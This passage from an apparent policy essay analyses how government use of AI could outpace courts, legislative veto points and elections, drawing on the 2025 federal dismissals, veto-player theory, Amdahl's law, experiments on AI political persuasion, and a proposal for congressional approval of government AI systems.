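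In February 2025 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) came close to the automated version of this example without AI. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, OPM told agencies on 12 February to dismiss most of their probationary employees by the end of the next day, then extended the deadline to 17 February. Agencies dismissed 25,406 people in less than a month. The unions sued two days after the extended deadline, and the first court order came nine days later. OPM had exempted 1,273 of the Justice Department's newer lawyers, whom the department said it needed partly to defend the president's orders in court.

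AI could hardly have made these dismissals much faster, but it might have made them harder to challenge. OPM gave agencies a form letter blaming each employee's performance, but its emails showed that officials were choosing people by how critical their jobs were, so Alsup could easily see that the stated reason was false. If AI had written 25,000 different letters, each citing something from the employee's file, a judge would have needed much longer to find the single decision behind them.

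### What courts can and cannot undo

A court can order an agency to reinstate people and pay their lost wages, but reinstatement becomes less realistic each month. By the time of Alsup's final judgment, many of the probationary employees had found other work, which was one reason he did not order reinstatement. Michigan Public's *A judge ruled their firings were illegal* (2025) reports a second reason, that he expected the Supreme Court to overrule any such order. He did require agencies to send the dismissed employees new letters explaining his decision, according to Government Executive's *Trump's mass probationary firings were illegal, judge concludes* (2025).

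Closed programmes are harder to restore than jobs, because they depend on staff who leave and partners who make other plans. The school district of Eureka, California, used a federal grant to hire more than a dozen psychologists and social workers. In December 2025 a judge permanently blocked the government from ending such grants, but the Education Department initially guaranteed only six months of funding. Thanawala reports that Eureka and other districts gave staff layoff notices or cut posts anyway. The states that had won the injunction had to return to court to argue that the department was evading it.

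Deportations can be permanent in practice. Howe describes how the Supreme Court twice let the government end the protected status of hundreds of thousands of Venezuelans while their case continued. The trial judge and then an appeals court ruled that ending it was unlawful. One of the Venezuelans' lawyers estimated that by then the government had probably deported thousands of people who had held this status. They probably cannot return, because the programme covers only people already in the country.

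A court can't restore a record if an agency has deleted the only copy. If an agency improperly copies records, a judge can order it to destroy the copies but will struggle to check that none remain or that nobody has already used them. Software can copy or delete a database in minutes, so an injunction could prevent this only if a court issued it before anyone outside the agency was likely to notice.

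Courts almost never order a new election because the first was held under unlawful rules. In 2022 the Supreme Court let Alabama use a map of congressional districts that a lower court had found probably unlawful, and Republicans won six of the state's seven seats. The Court upheld the lower court's ruling in 2023, and Democrats won a second seat under a new map in 2024. By then, the people elected in 2022 had served their full terms and voted on legislation throughout. A ruler who wants lasting control would gain most from winning an election before courts can strike down the rules it was held under.

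### Speed as a way around injunctions

O'Keefe and colleagues warn that AI could finish an unlawful action before a judge can halt it. This risk exists even if judges work exactly as they do now. The people harmed would have to sue afterwards, and the Administrative Procedure Act does not allow money damages. The researchers ask whether Congress should create a right to damages for people whose rights the government violates using AI. They are also concerned that preliminary injunctions are becoming harder to get.

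This argument is convincing for deleted data and deportations, but weaker for many of the things AI does fastest. An agency that uses software to change millions of records in a day can usually change them back just as fast. In spring 2025, DHS restored thousands of student records within weeks of terminating them. The lasting harm tends to come later, when people leave the country, take another job or lose their homes. A court therefore has some time to act after the software has finished, although people who panic may leave the country at once.

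Courts can also act very quickly. In August 2025 the government tried to fly unaccompanied children to Guatemala during a holiday weekend, giving some shelters two hours' notice. The children's lawyers filed an emergency motion just after 1 a.m. on Sunday, according to Reuters (2025). The court woke Judge Sparkle Sooknanan at about 2:30, and Time reports that she issued a first order at 4 a.m. When she heard that the deportations were already under way, she moved the hearing earlier and extended the order to all unaccompanied Guatemalan children. Gonzalez, Santana and Peltz (2025), in *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's deportation flights for Guatemalan children*, report that some children were waiting on the tarmac and the government had planned to remove nearly 700.

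The lawyers won because they had some warning. On the Friday they noticed that officials were cancelling the children's court hearings, and on the Saturday evening they learned of a list of children to be sent back. They also had time to act because buses and planes take hours to organise. In the Venezuelan case five months earlier, Judge Boasberg ruled on the day of the lawsuit, but the flights went ahead and the government said his order had come too late. An agency that cancels benefits or copies a database gives no such warning, so having a judge ready to rule overnight would not help.

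### Whether centralisation and automatic compliance would help

A court should be able to stop a policy more easily when one system makes every decision than when a large bureaucracy does, because the agency only has to switch the system off. When thousands of officials carry out a policy, each has to learn of the court's order and understand it. Some of the New Jersey violations may simply have been failures to pass on a message.

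But central control also makes disobedience easier, because one person can decide to leave the system running. The system's speed also makes any gap in a court's protection more dangerous. Suppose a court stops the automated agency before it dismisses anyone, but a higher court suspends the injunction for two days and then restores it. Officials working by hand would dismiss 200 people in that time, while the automated agency would dismiss all 5,000. Higher courts would have to treat even a brief suspension as if it were the final decision.

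O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether the government's AI could be designed to comply with court orders automatically. This seems technically simple for an order to stop dismissing people. Complying with an order to give detainees fair hearings requires judgement, and a system that followed the government's reading of the order would repeat the current disputes faster. The executive would also have to buy and maintain a system that limits executive power, so Congress would probably need to require it.

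Automatic compliance would also mean obeying court orders that turn out to be wrong. In 2022 a Texas judge struck down the Biden administration's priorities for immigration arrests, and the Supreme Court refused to suspend the ruling. Howe notes that the Court took another eleven months to decide that the two states behind the lawsuit had lacked standing to sue. The government could not apply its priorities during those months. Still, a government can resume a delayed policy after it wins, while a person deported by mistake may never get back. That is a good reason to make compliance automatic at least when a court blocks an action that can't be reversed.

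Judges would also need to know what the system was doing. They normally review an agency's decision on the record the agency supplies. Just Security counted 90 cases in which courts had distrusted the government's information. Alsup could work out who had ordered the dismissals because officials had discussed them by email. If one system had chosen the employees and written the letters, the equivalent evidence would be its instructions and logs, and Alsup would have had to know they existed before ordering the government to produce them.

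### AI for challengers and judges

AI can also help people who challenge the government in court. Drafting an emergency motion is mostly reading and writing, so a model could turn a client's documents into a first draft within minutes. It could also compare thousands of dismissal letters and find a pattern that a single employee would miss. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether such tools can help citizens defend their rights, and how to keep the government from having much better ones. The government's main advantage is probably its data, since an agency can search the files of everyone affected while each challenger sees only a few.

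A thousand people can each use AI to write a good petition in an afternoon, but judges will then have more to read, and the petitions may wait in the same queue. Class actions would ease this problem, which is one reason the limits on them matter.

Federal courts have been cautious about using AI themselves. In July 2025 their administrative office issued interim guidance that allows courts to use AI but warns judges against delegating decisions to it. That October, two federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, told the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee that their staff had used AI to draft rulings, which the judges had withdrawn because of serious errors. One of the rulings was a temporary restraining order, which a judge must decide quickly, with little time to check the work.

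O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that keeping the balance between the branches may require giving courts better AI sooner, so they can keep up with the executive. A judge facing an automated dismissal campaign could use it to search the government's records overnight and check whether they support the stated reasons. The judge would still have to hear the government's answer before issuing anything longer than a short emergency order. Better tools could shorten the weeks between a restraining order and an injunction, but they would help little in the hours before anyone sues.

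## Votes, fixed terms and waiting periods that faster work cannot remove

Courts slow a government down only when someone sues, but votes, fixed terms and waiting periods delay any government that wants to change the law. These delays limit how quickly a lawful takeover can happen. However, a majority can sometimes vote to remove a delay, and many delays don't apply to powers that a president can already use alone.

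### Veto players

In *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*, Tsebelis (2000) counts veto players, the people or bodies that must agree before a policy can change, to explain why some countries change their laws more easily than others. The United States has three: the House, the Senate and the president, although two thirds of each chamber can overrule the president. In Greece, parliament alone can change a law.

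Suppose the army's budget is $50 billion. The House wants $60 billion and the Senate $80 billion, and each prefers whichever figure is closer to its own. The House will accept anything from $50 billion to $70 billion, and the Senate anything from $50 billion to $110 billion, so any figure between $50 billion and $70 billion can pass. But if the president wants only $40 billion and would veto an increase, and Congress can't override the veto, the budget stays at $50 billion. Using AI to draft budgets faster would not change which figures can pass.

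Change is harder when there are more veto players or when they disagree more. In the European Union, for example, every member government could in practice block a law until 1987. Once the governments agreed to decide many questions by a large majority instead, they passed hundreds of laws and completed the single market within five years.

A veto player adds no further obstacle to changing policy if its views lie between those of the others. For the same reason, a disciplined party that controlled the House, the Senate and the presidency would act as a single veto player. Tsebelis treated this as hypothetical because American parties were too undisciplined, but their members now vote together much more reliably.

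Tsebelis (2002) argues in *Veto Players* that vetoes preserve bad policies as well as good ones, so he does not claim that more vetoes are always better. He also argues that when politicians can't change the law, judges and officials tend to make policy themselves, and that deadlock in a presidential system can end in military rule. Delays that block lawful change may therefore make unlawful change more tempting.

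### The American delays

| Delay | What the rule requires | Where the rule comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary laws | A majority in both chambers and the president's signature, or two thirds of both chambers | Constitution |
| Ending debate in the Senate | 60 of 100 votes for most bills | The Senate's own rules |
| Senior appointments | A majority in the Senate | Constitution |
| Spending | New funds from Congress, for many agencies every year | Constitution, statutes and custom |
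| Elections | The House and a third of the Senate every two years, the president every four | Constitution |
| Constitutional amendments | Two thirds of both chambers, then 38 of 50 states | Constitution |

The time these procedures take depends little on the amount of work. The states ratified the 26th Amendment, which lowered the voting age to 18, in 100 days in 1971 because almost everyone agreed with it. The 27th Amendment, a single sentence about congressional pay, took from 1789 to 1992 because hardly anyone cared about it for most of that time.

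Fixed terms are the firmest of these limits. Congress could move election day, which a statute sets, but it could not extend anyone's term, because the Constitution ends each term on a fixed date in January. A president who cancelled an election would still have no legal claim to stay in office after the term ended on 20 January.

Budgets give Congress a regular chance to refuse funding, and the Constitution limits funds for the army to two years at a time. Congress can weaken this check by approving money years in advance. In July 2025 it gave Immigration and Customs Enforcement about $75 billion that the agency can spend until September 2029, after the next presidential election.

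The states also run their own police forces and elections, so a president who replaced every federal official with AI that obeyed him would still not control the people who count the votes. The Supreme Court held in *Printz v. United States* (1997) that the federal government cannot order state officers to carry out a federal programme. In October 2025 a federal judge permanently blocked Trump's attempt to require proof of citizenship on the national voter registration form, because the Constitution gives power over elections to the states and Congress.

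However, all these rules also make it harder to reverse any policy already in force, including one that a president introduced alone the day before. Rozenshtein counts more than 40 national emergencies still in effect and argues that presidents can finish acting on an emergency before Congress reacts. Congress needs two thirds of both chambers to end an emergency against the president's wishes. In 2019 both chambers voted to end Trump's emergency at the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House could not override him.

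### Britain, where one majority can act in days

Tsebelis counts only one veto player in the United Kingdom. A government with a reliable majority in the House of Commons can change almost any law, including rules that other countries put in a constitution, and courts can't strike down an act of Parliament. The unelected House of Lords can delay most bills for about a year but rarely holds up urgent ones. On a single Saturday in April 2025, Parliament debated and passed a law that let ministers direct steel companies to keep their furnaces running.

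One exception that matters a great deal for a takeover is that the House of Lords can still veto any bill extending the life of a parliament beyond five years. This veto is weaker than it looks, because the law doesn't limit how many new members a prime minister can have appointed to the Lords.

Britain has had this system for more than a century without a takeover of the kind Hungary saw, so the number of veto players can't fully explain the difference. A British prime minister also needs the support of the Commons from day to day, and the party's members can remove a leader quickly. Liz Truss, for example, announced her resignation within seven weeks of taking office in 2022.

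AI would probably speed up lawful change more in Britain than in the United States. Where approval takes a day, most of the delay comes from preparing the legislation, which AI can shorten.

### How much faster a 24-month process can get

A reform might need 24 months: 18 for the work, 2 for waiting periods and 4 to win consent, one after the other.

| Case | Work | Waiting | Consent | Total months |
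|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 18 | 2 | 4 | 24 |
| Work 20 times faster | 0.9 | 2 | 4 | 6.9 |
| Instant work | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Instant work and a lawful waiver of the waiting period | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Doing the work 20 times faster makes the whole reform only about three and a half times faster. Making the work instant would save less than one more month, while a lawful waiver, such as the good cause exception for federal rules, would save two months.

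This is Amdahl's law, named after Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about computers in 1967. If work is a share *p* of the total time and AI does it *s* times faster, the whole process becomes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. Here *p* is 0.75 and *s* is 20, which gives about 3.5. However large *s* becomes, the speedup can't exceed 1 / (1 − *p*), which is 4. If only 6 of the 24 months were work, the process would still take 18 months even if AI did the work instantly.

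This ceiling applies to one reform at a time, and a government usually wants many. Suppose there are 30 reforms like this one and enough staff to work on three at once. The staff would need ten rounds of 18 months, and the last three reforms would then take another six months, so the programme would take fifteen and a half years. AI could do the work for all 30 at once. If everyone who has to consent could also consider them all at once, the programme would take 6.9 months, which is about 27 times faster.

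In practice, legislators and other reviewers would struggle to keep up. If they can consider only five reforms at a time, consent takes six four-month rounds and the programme takes almost 27 months. That is still far less than fifteen years, but nearly all of the time is now spent on review. Reviewers would be under pressure to approve bundles of reforms without reading them. If they did, consent would take less time, but only because they were no longer checking the reforms.

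The US Senate has already sped up confirmations without AI. O'Keefe notes that the Senate would have little time for anything else if it had to approve every official, and that it may already have too many posts to confirm. In September 2025 the Republican majority changed the rules so that a single vote could confirm a batch of nominees. Senators confirmed 48 people that way the same month and 107 in October. Legislators could use AI to read more, but they would still need time to debate what they had read.

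### Whether chatbots can win consent sooner

AI would also shorten the time it takes to get people's consent if it could persuade them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest experiments, which collected 76,977 responses from British adults. Nineteen models argued for positions on 707 political issues, in conversations averaging nine minutes. The models moved people's opinions by an average of 9.4 points on a 100-point scale, compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the best combination of model, training and instructions would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who had disagreed at the start. In one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month.

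The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. Telling a model to focus on information made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to persuade. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. In the most persuasive combinations, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The researchers also made a small open model as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o by having a second model choose its best replies. A government therefore could not easily keep this technology from its opponents.

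Chatbots changed American voters' views of candidates less than they changed British adults' views on policy. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments by David Rand, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues during three election campaigns. In the United States, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.51 points towards him. In Canada and Poland, the chatbots moved opposition voters by about 10 points. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the American experiment had 2,306 participants, who knew that the AI would try to persuade them.

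Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared AI with existing campaign methods in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. In the first, chatbots raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay the lower in-state college fees by about 20 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5 points. The models never refused to argue the side they were given, so refusals would not obstruct this kind of persuasion, though they might obstruct other parts of a power grab.

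*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI moved opinions 4.6 points more than 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, even though the debaters chose the issues and prepared in advance. The AI's advantage came from writing longer replies much faster. When the researchers limited it to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters they had coached. The AI's effect had also fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 when they contacted participants again five to ten months later, so a government that needed lasting support would have to keep the conversations going.

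AI can also change what people do without changing their minds. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports that conversations with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition in one experiment and 19.7 points more likely in another. The approaches that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The extra signatures came mostly from people who already sympathised with the cause.

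Researchers paid people to take part in nearly all these experiments, but a campaign would have to get voters' attention some other way. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) estimates that it costs about $48 to win a vote with AI and $100 with ordinary campaign advertising. The estimate assumes that a conversation costs about five cents to run and persuades one person in 20, so running the model costs only about a dollar per vote. Most of the remaining $47 is presumably the cost of getting people to talk to it.

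Effects found in surveys can also disappear in a real campaign. AAAS's *Public information campaign mostly fails to enhance trust in elections* describes a 2024 field experiment in Texas in which messages about election security did not increase conservative voters' general confidence in elections, although similar messages had worked well in surveys. The messages did not involve AI conversations, so the experiment suggests only that the effects of AI conversations in surveys might not carry over to a campaign.

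CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) reports that a growing number of candidates in the 2026 midterms used AI agents to text with voters, and that such agents can hold thousands of conversations a day. Millions of Americans also now ask chatbots about elections, according to *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026). Whoever controls a popular chatbot can therefore reach these people without paying for their attention.

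If one side got a fifth of voters to talk to its chatbot just before an election, and each conversation moved opinion by 3.9 points, average opinion would move by about 0.8 points. That could decide a close election but would not normally produce a two-thirds majority. However, small shifts can count for more in an electoral system like Hungary's, which gives the winner extra seats. If both sides used chatbots, much of the effect would probably cancel out.

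Warning people about AI persuasion also makes it less effective. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed some of their 3,208 participants a short notice explaining that someone can instruct a chatbot to persuade and that it may present information selectively. The notice roughly halved how much participants' opinions changed. A government is unlikely to put such a notice on its own chatbot, but its opponents and the press could spread the same warning.

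Rozenshtein worries about the volume of government messages, which the First Amendment does not restrict. He imagines a presidential AI system in 2027 that answers a scandal by sending different messages to different citizens until nobody can follow the congressional investigation. The British experiments give this limited support, since personalising arguments hardly made them more persuasive and conversations persuaded people much better than written messages did. But the experiments measured changes of opinion, and a government might only need to confuse people for a few weeks.

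None of these experiments tested legislators, who cast most of the votes that a lawful takeover needs. A nine-minute conversation is unlikely to outweigh a senator's concerns about the party, donors and the next election. The petition results suggest that AI could more plausibly sway senators by getting thousands of sympathetic voters to contact them within a few days. This might work the first few times, until senators began to assume that a chatbot was behind every wave of messages.

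### Strategy and loopholes

AI could also help a government bargain with people it can't persuade. Tsebelis points out that whoever makes the proposal can choose the version they like best among those the others will accept. In the army budget example, without the president's veto, the Senate could propose $70 billion, the most the House would accept, but it would have to know the House's limit. A model could estimate that limit from years of votes and speeches, saving weeks of negotiation. If no figure suits everyone, the model could search for a concession on some other subject, as Hitler did to win over the Centre Party.

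A government can also look for a procedure that avoids the veto. When President Mitterrand refused to sign the French government's ordinances in the 1980s, the right-wing majority passed the same measures in parliament as ordinary laws, which he couldn't block. An AI model could search thousands of statutes for less obvious routes.

O'Keefe expects AI to be good at finding legal loopholes, as do Davidson and colleagues, but they infer this from AI's general abilities and report no test of this skill. There is little evidence from government so far. In 2025 SweetREX made errors even at the simpler job of comparing rules with their statutes. Current models are far more capable, and they seem well suited to searching a long text for an overlooked gap. It is harder to predict whether a court would accept what they found.

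Loopholes would favour the president even if Congress had equally good AI. The president can act alone to use a loophole, but Congress usually has to pass a law to close it, and the president can veto that law. If both sides found the same ten loopholes on the same day, the president could use them all before Congress closed any.

### How a majority can repeal a delay

The most direct way to avoid a delay is to vote to abolish it, as Britain did in 2019. A law from 2011 fixed the dates of elections and required two thirds of the Commons to call an early one. On 28 October the government asked for an early election and won the vote by 299 to 70, but it needed 434 votes in favour. The next day the Commons passed a short bill that set an election date despite the 2011 law. The bill needed only a simple majority because the two-thirds rule was in an ordinary law, which another ordinary law could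 override.

The US Senate's 60-vote rule has the same weakness. Simple majorities removed it for most nominations in 2013 and for Supreme Court nominations in 2017, and could do the same for bills. Many other protections in the United States are set by ordinary law, including the job protections of civil servants and the number of Supreme Court justices. A disciplined party that held both chambers and the presidency could abandon the 60-vote rule, enlarge the Court and fill the new seats within weeks. The American system would then work much more like the British one, except for what the Constitution fixes.

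A delay is safer if the rule for changing it is equally demanding. Hungary's four-fifths requirement failed because a two-thirds vote could repeal it. The US amendment procedure is better protected, since changing it takes an amendment. Sweden requires parliament to approve a constitutional amendment twice, with a general election in between, and abolishing that requirement takes the same steps. The election gives voters a chance to remove the majority, but only if they know about the amendment before they vote. El Salvador's assembly denied voters that chance by approving its change to the amendment procedure after they had already elected the next assembly.

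Delays also last because members of the majority want to keep them. In 1937 Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress to enlarge the Supreme Court. The Constitution allowed this, and his party held about three quarters of the Senate, but many Democrats opposed the plan and the Senate sent it back to committee. Senators have similarly kept the 60-vote rule for bills because each party expects to be in the minority again. That reason disappears once a party believes it will never lose another election. AI can draft a repeal sooner but otherwise has little to do with whether a majority keeps these delays.

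### O'Keefe's proposal for approval by Congress

O'Keefe proposes adding a new delay to these existing ones, aimed at government AI. Congress would list "Protected Use Cases", the government functions where misuse would be most dangerous to the constitutional order and hardest to correct. His candidates include criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic use of the military. A statute would ban AI from these functions by default, much as the Posse Comitatus Act bars the regular army from enforcing the law at home unless Congress or the Constitution allows it.

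To use a system for one of these functions, the president would send Congress a description of it, its test results, the planned safeguards, and a statement of the people and purposes it would serve. Congress could negotiate changes and then pass an ordinary law approving that one system. The law could make the approval expire after a fixed period, require regular reports, or cancel the approval if the government broke its conditions. Employees who deliberately used an unapproved system, and companies that deliberately helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties.

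O'Keefe would exempt testing and development from approval, so that agencies would have something specific to propose. He would also exempt "narrow" AI, because it seems unlikely to replace enough officials to be destabilising. With these exemptions, many agencies would never need approval.

O'Keefe's ban would mainly change what happens when Congress can't agree. At present, the president remains free during a deadlock to use AI wherever existing law allows it, whereas under the ban the system would stay switched off.

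O'Keefe accepts the main objection, which is that Congress is unpopular and gridlocked, and that giving it complex technical decisions could badly damage the government's ability to function. Police might miss serious crimes because senators were occupied with other disputes. But he replies that it is hard to imagine the executive's use of AI ending well without stronger oversight, and that Congress has handled this level of detail before. Early Congresses set the exact number of troops and their daily rations, and Congress is still closely involved in major defence purchases. He would also create a research office for Congress with its own AI experts, separate staff for the majority and minority parties, and secure facilities for examining classified systems.

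O'Keefe's reply makes a better case for oversight than for Congress's ability to provide it in time. He himself doubts that more resources would wake Congress from its "current slumber". Counting rations is much easier than judging a model, and rations don't become obsolete. If an approval took two years, the approved model would be several generations old by the time anyone used it. O'Keefe would let Congress authorise some updates in advance, but if that permission were broad enough to cover a new model, the president could install one that Congress had never examined.

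The exemption for narrow AI could also allow systems that do a lot of harm. Robodebt, MiDAS and the student visa revocations needed nothing more advanced than narrow AI, and a president could use similar systems against opponents without asking Congress. O'Keefe's proposal targets systems that replace officials who might refuse, which is a different danger.

Enforcement would also be difficult. O'Keefe compares his penalties to those in the Antideficiency Act, which forbids officials to spend money Congress has not provided, but prosecutors have hardly ever used that act's criminal penalties. The Justice Department would have to prosecute people for doing what the president wanted, and the president could pardon them. Companies would have more to fear, because a later administration could still seek civil penalties from them.

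The proposal would help least against a president whose party controlled both chambers and voted as a bloc, since that party would approve whatever the president asked for. Expiry dates would reduce this problem, because an approval that lapsed after two years would need renewal after the next House election, when another party might hold the majority.

A president who wanted these systems could also veto the ban, so Congress would probably have to attach it to a bill the president needed, as it did to reverse the shutdown layoffs.
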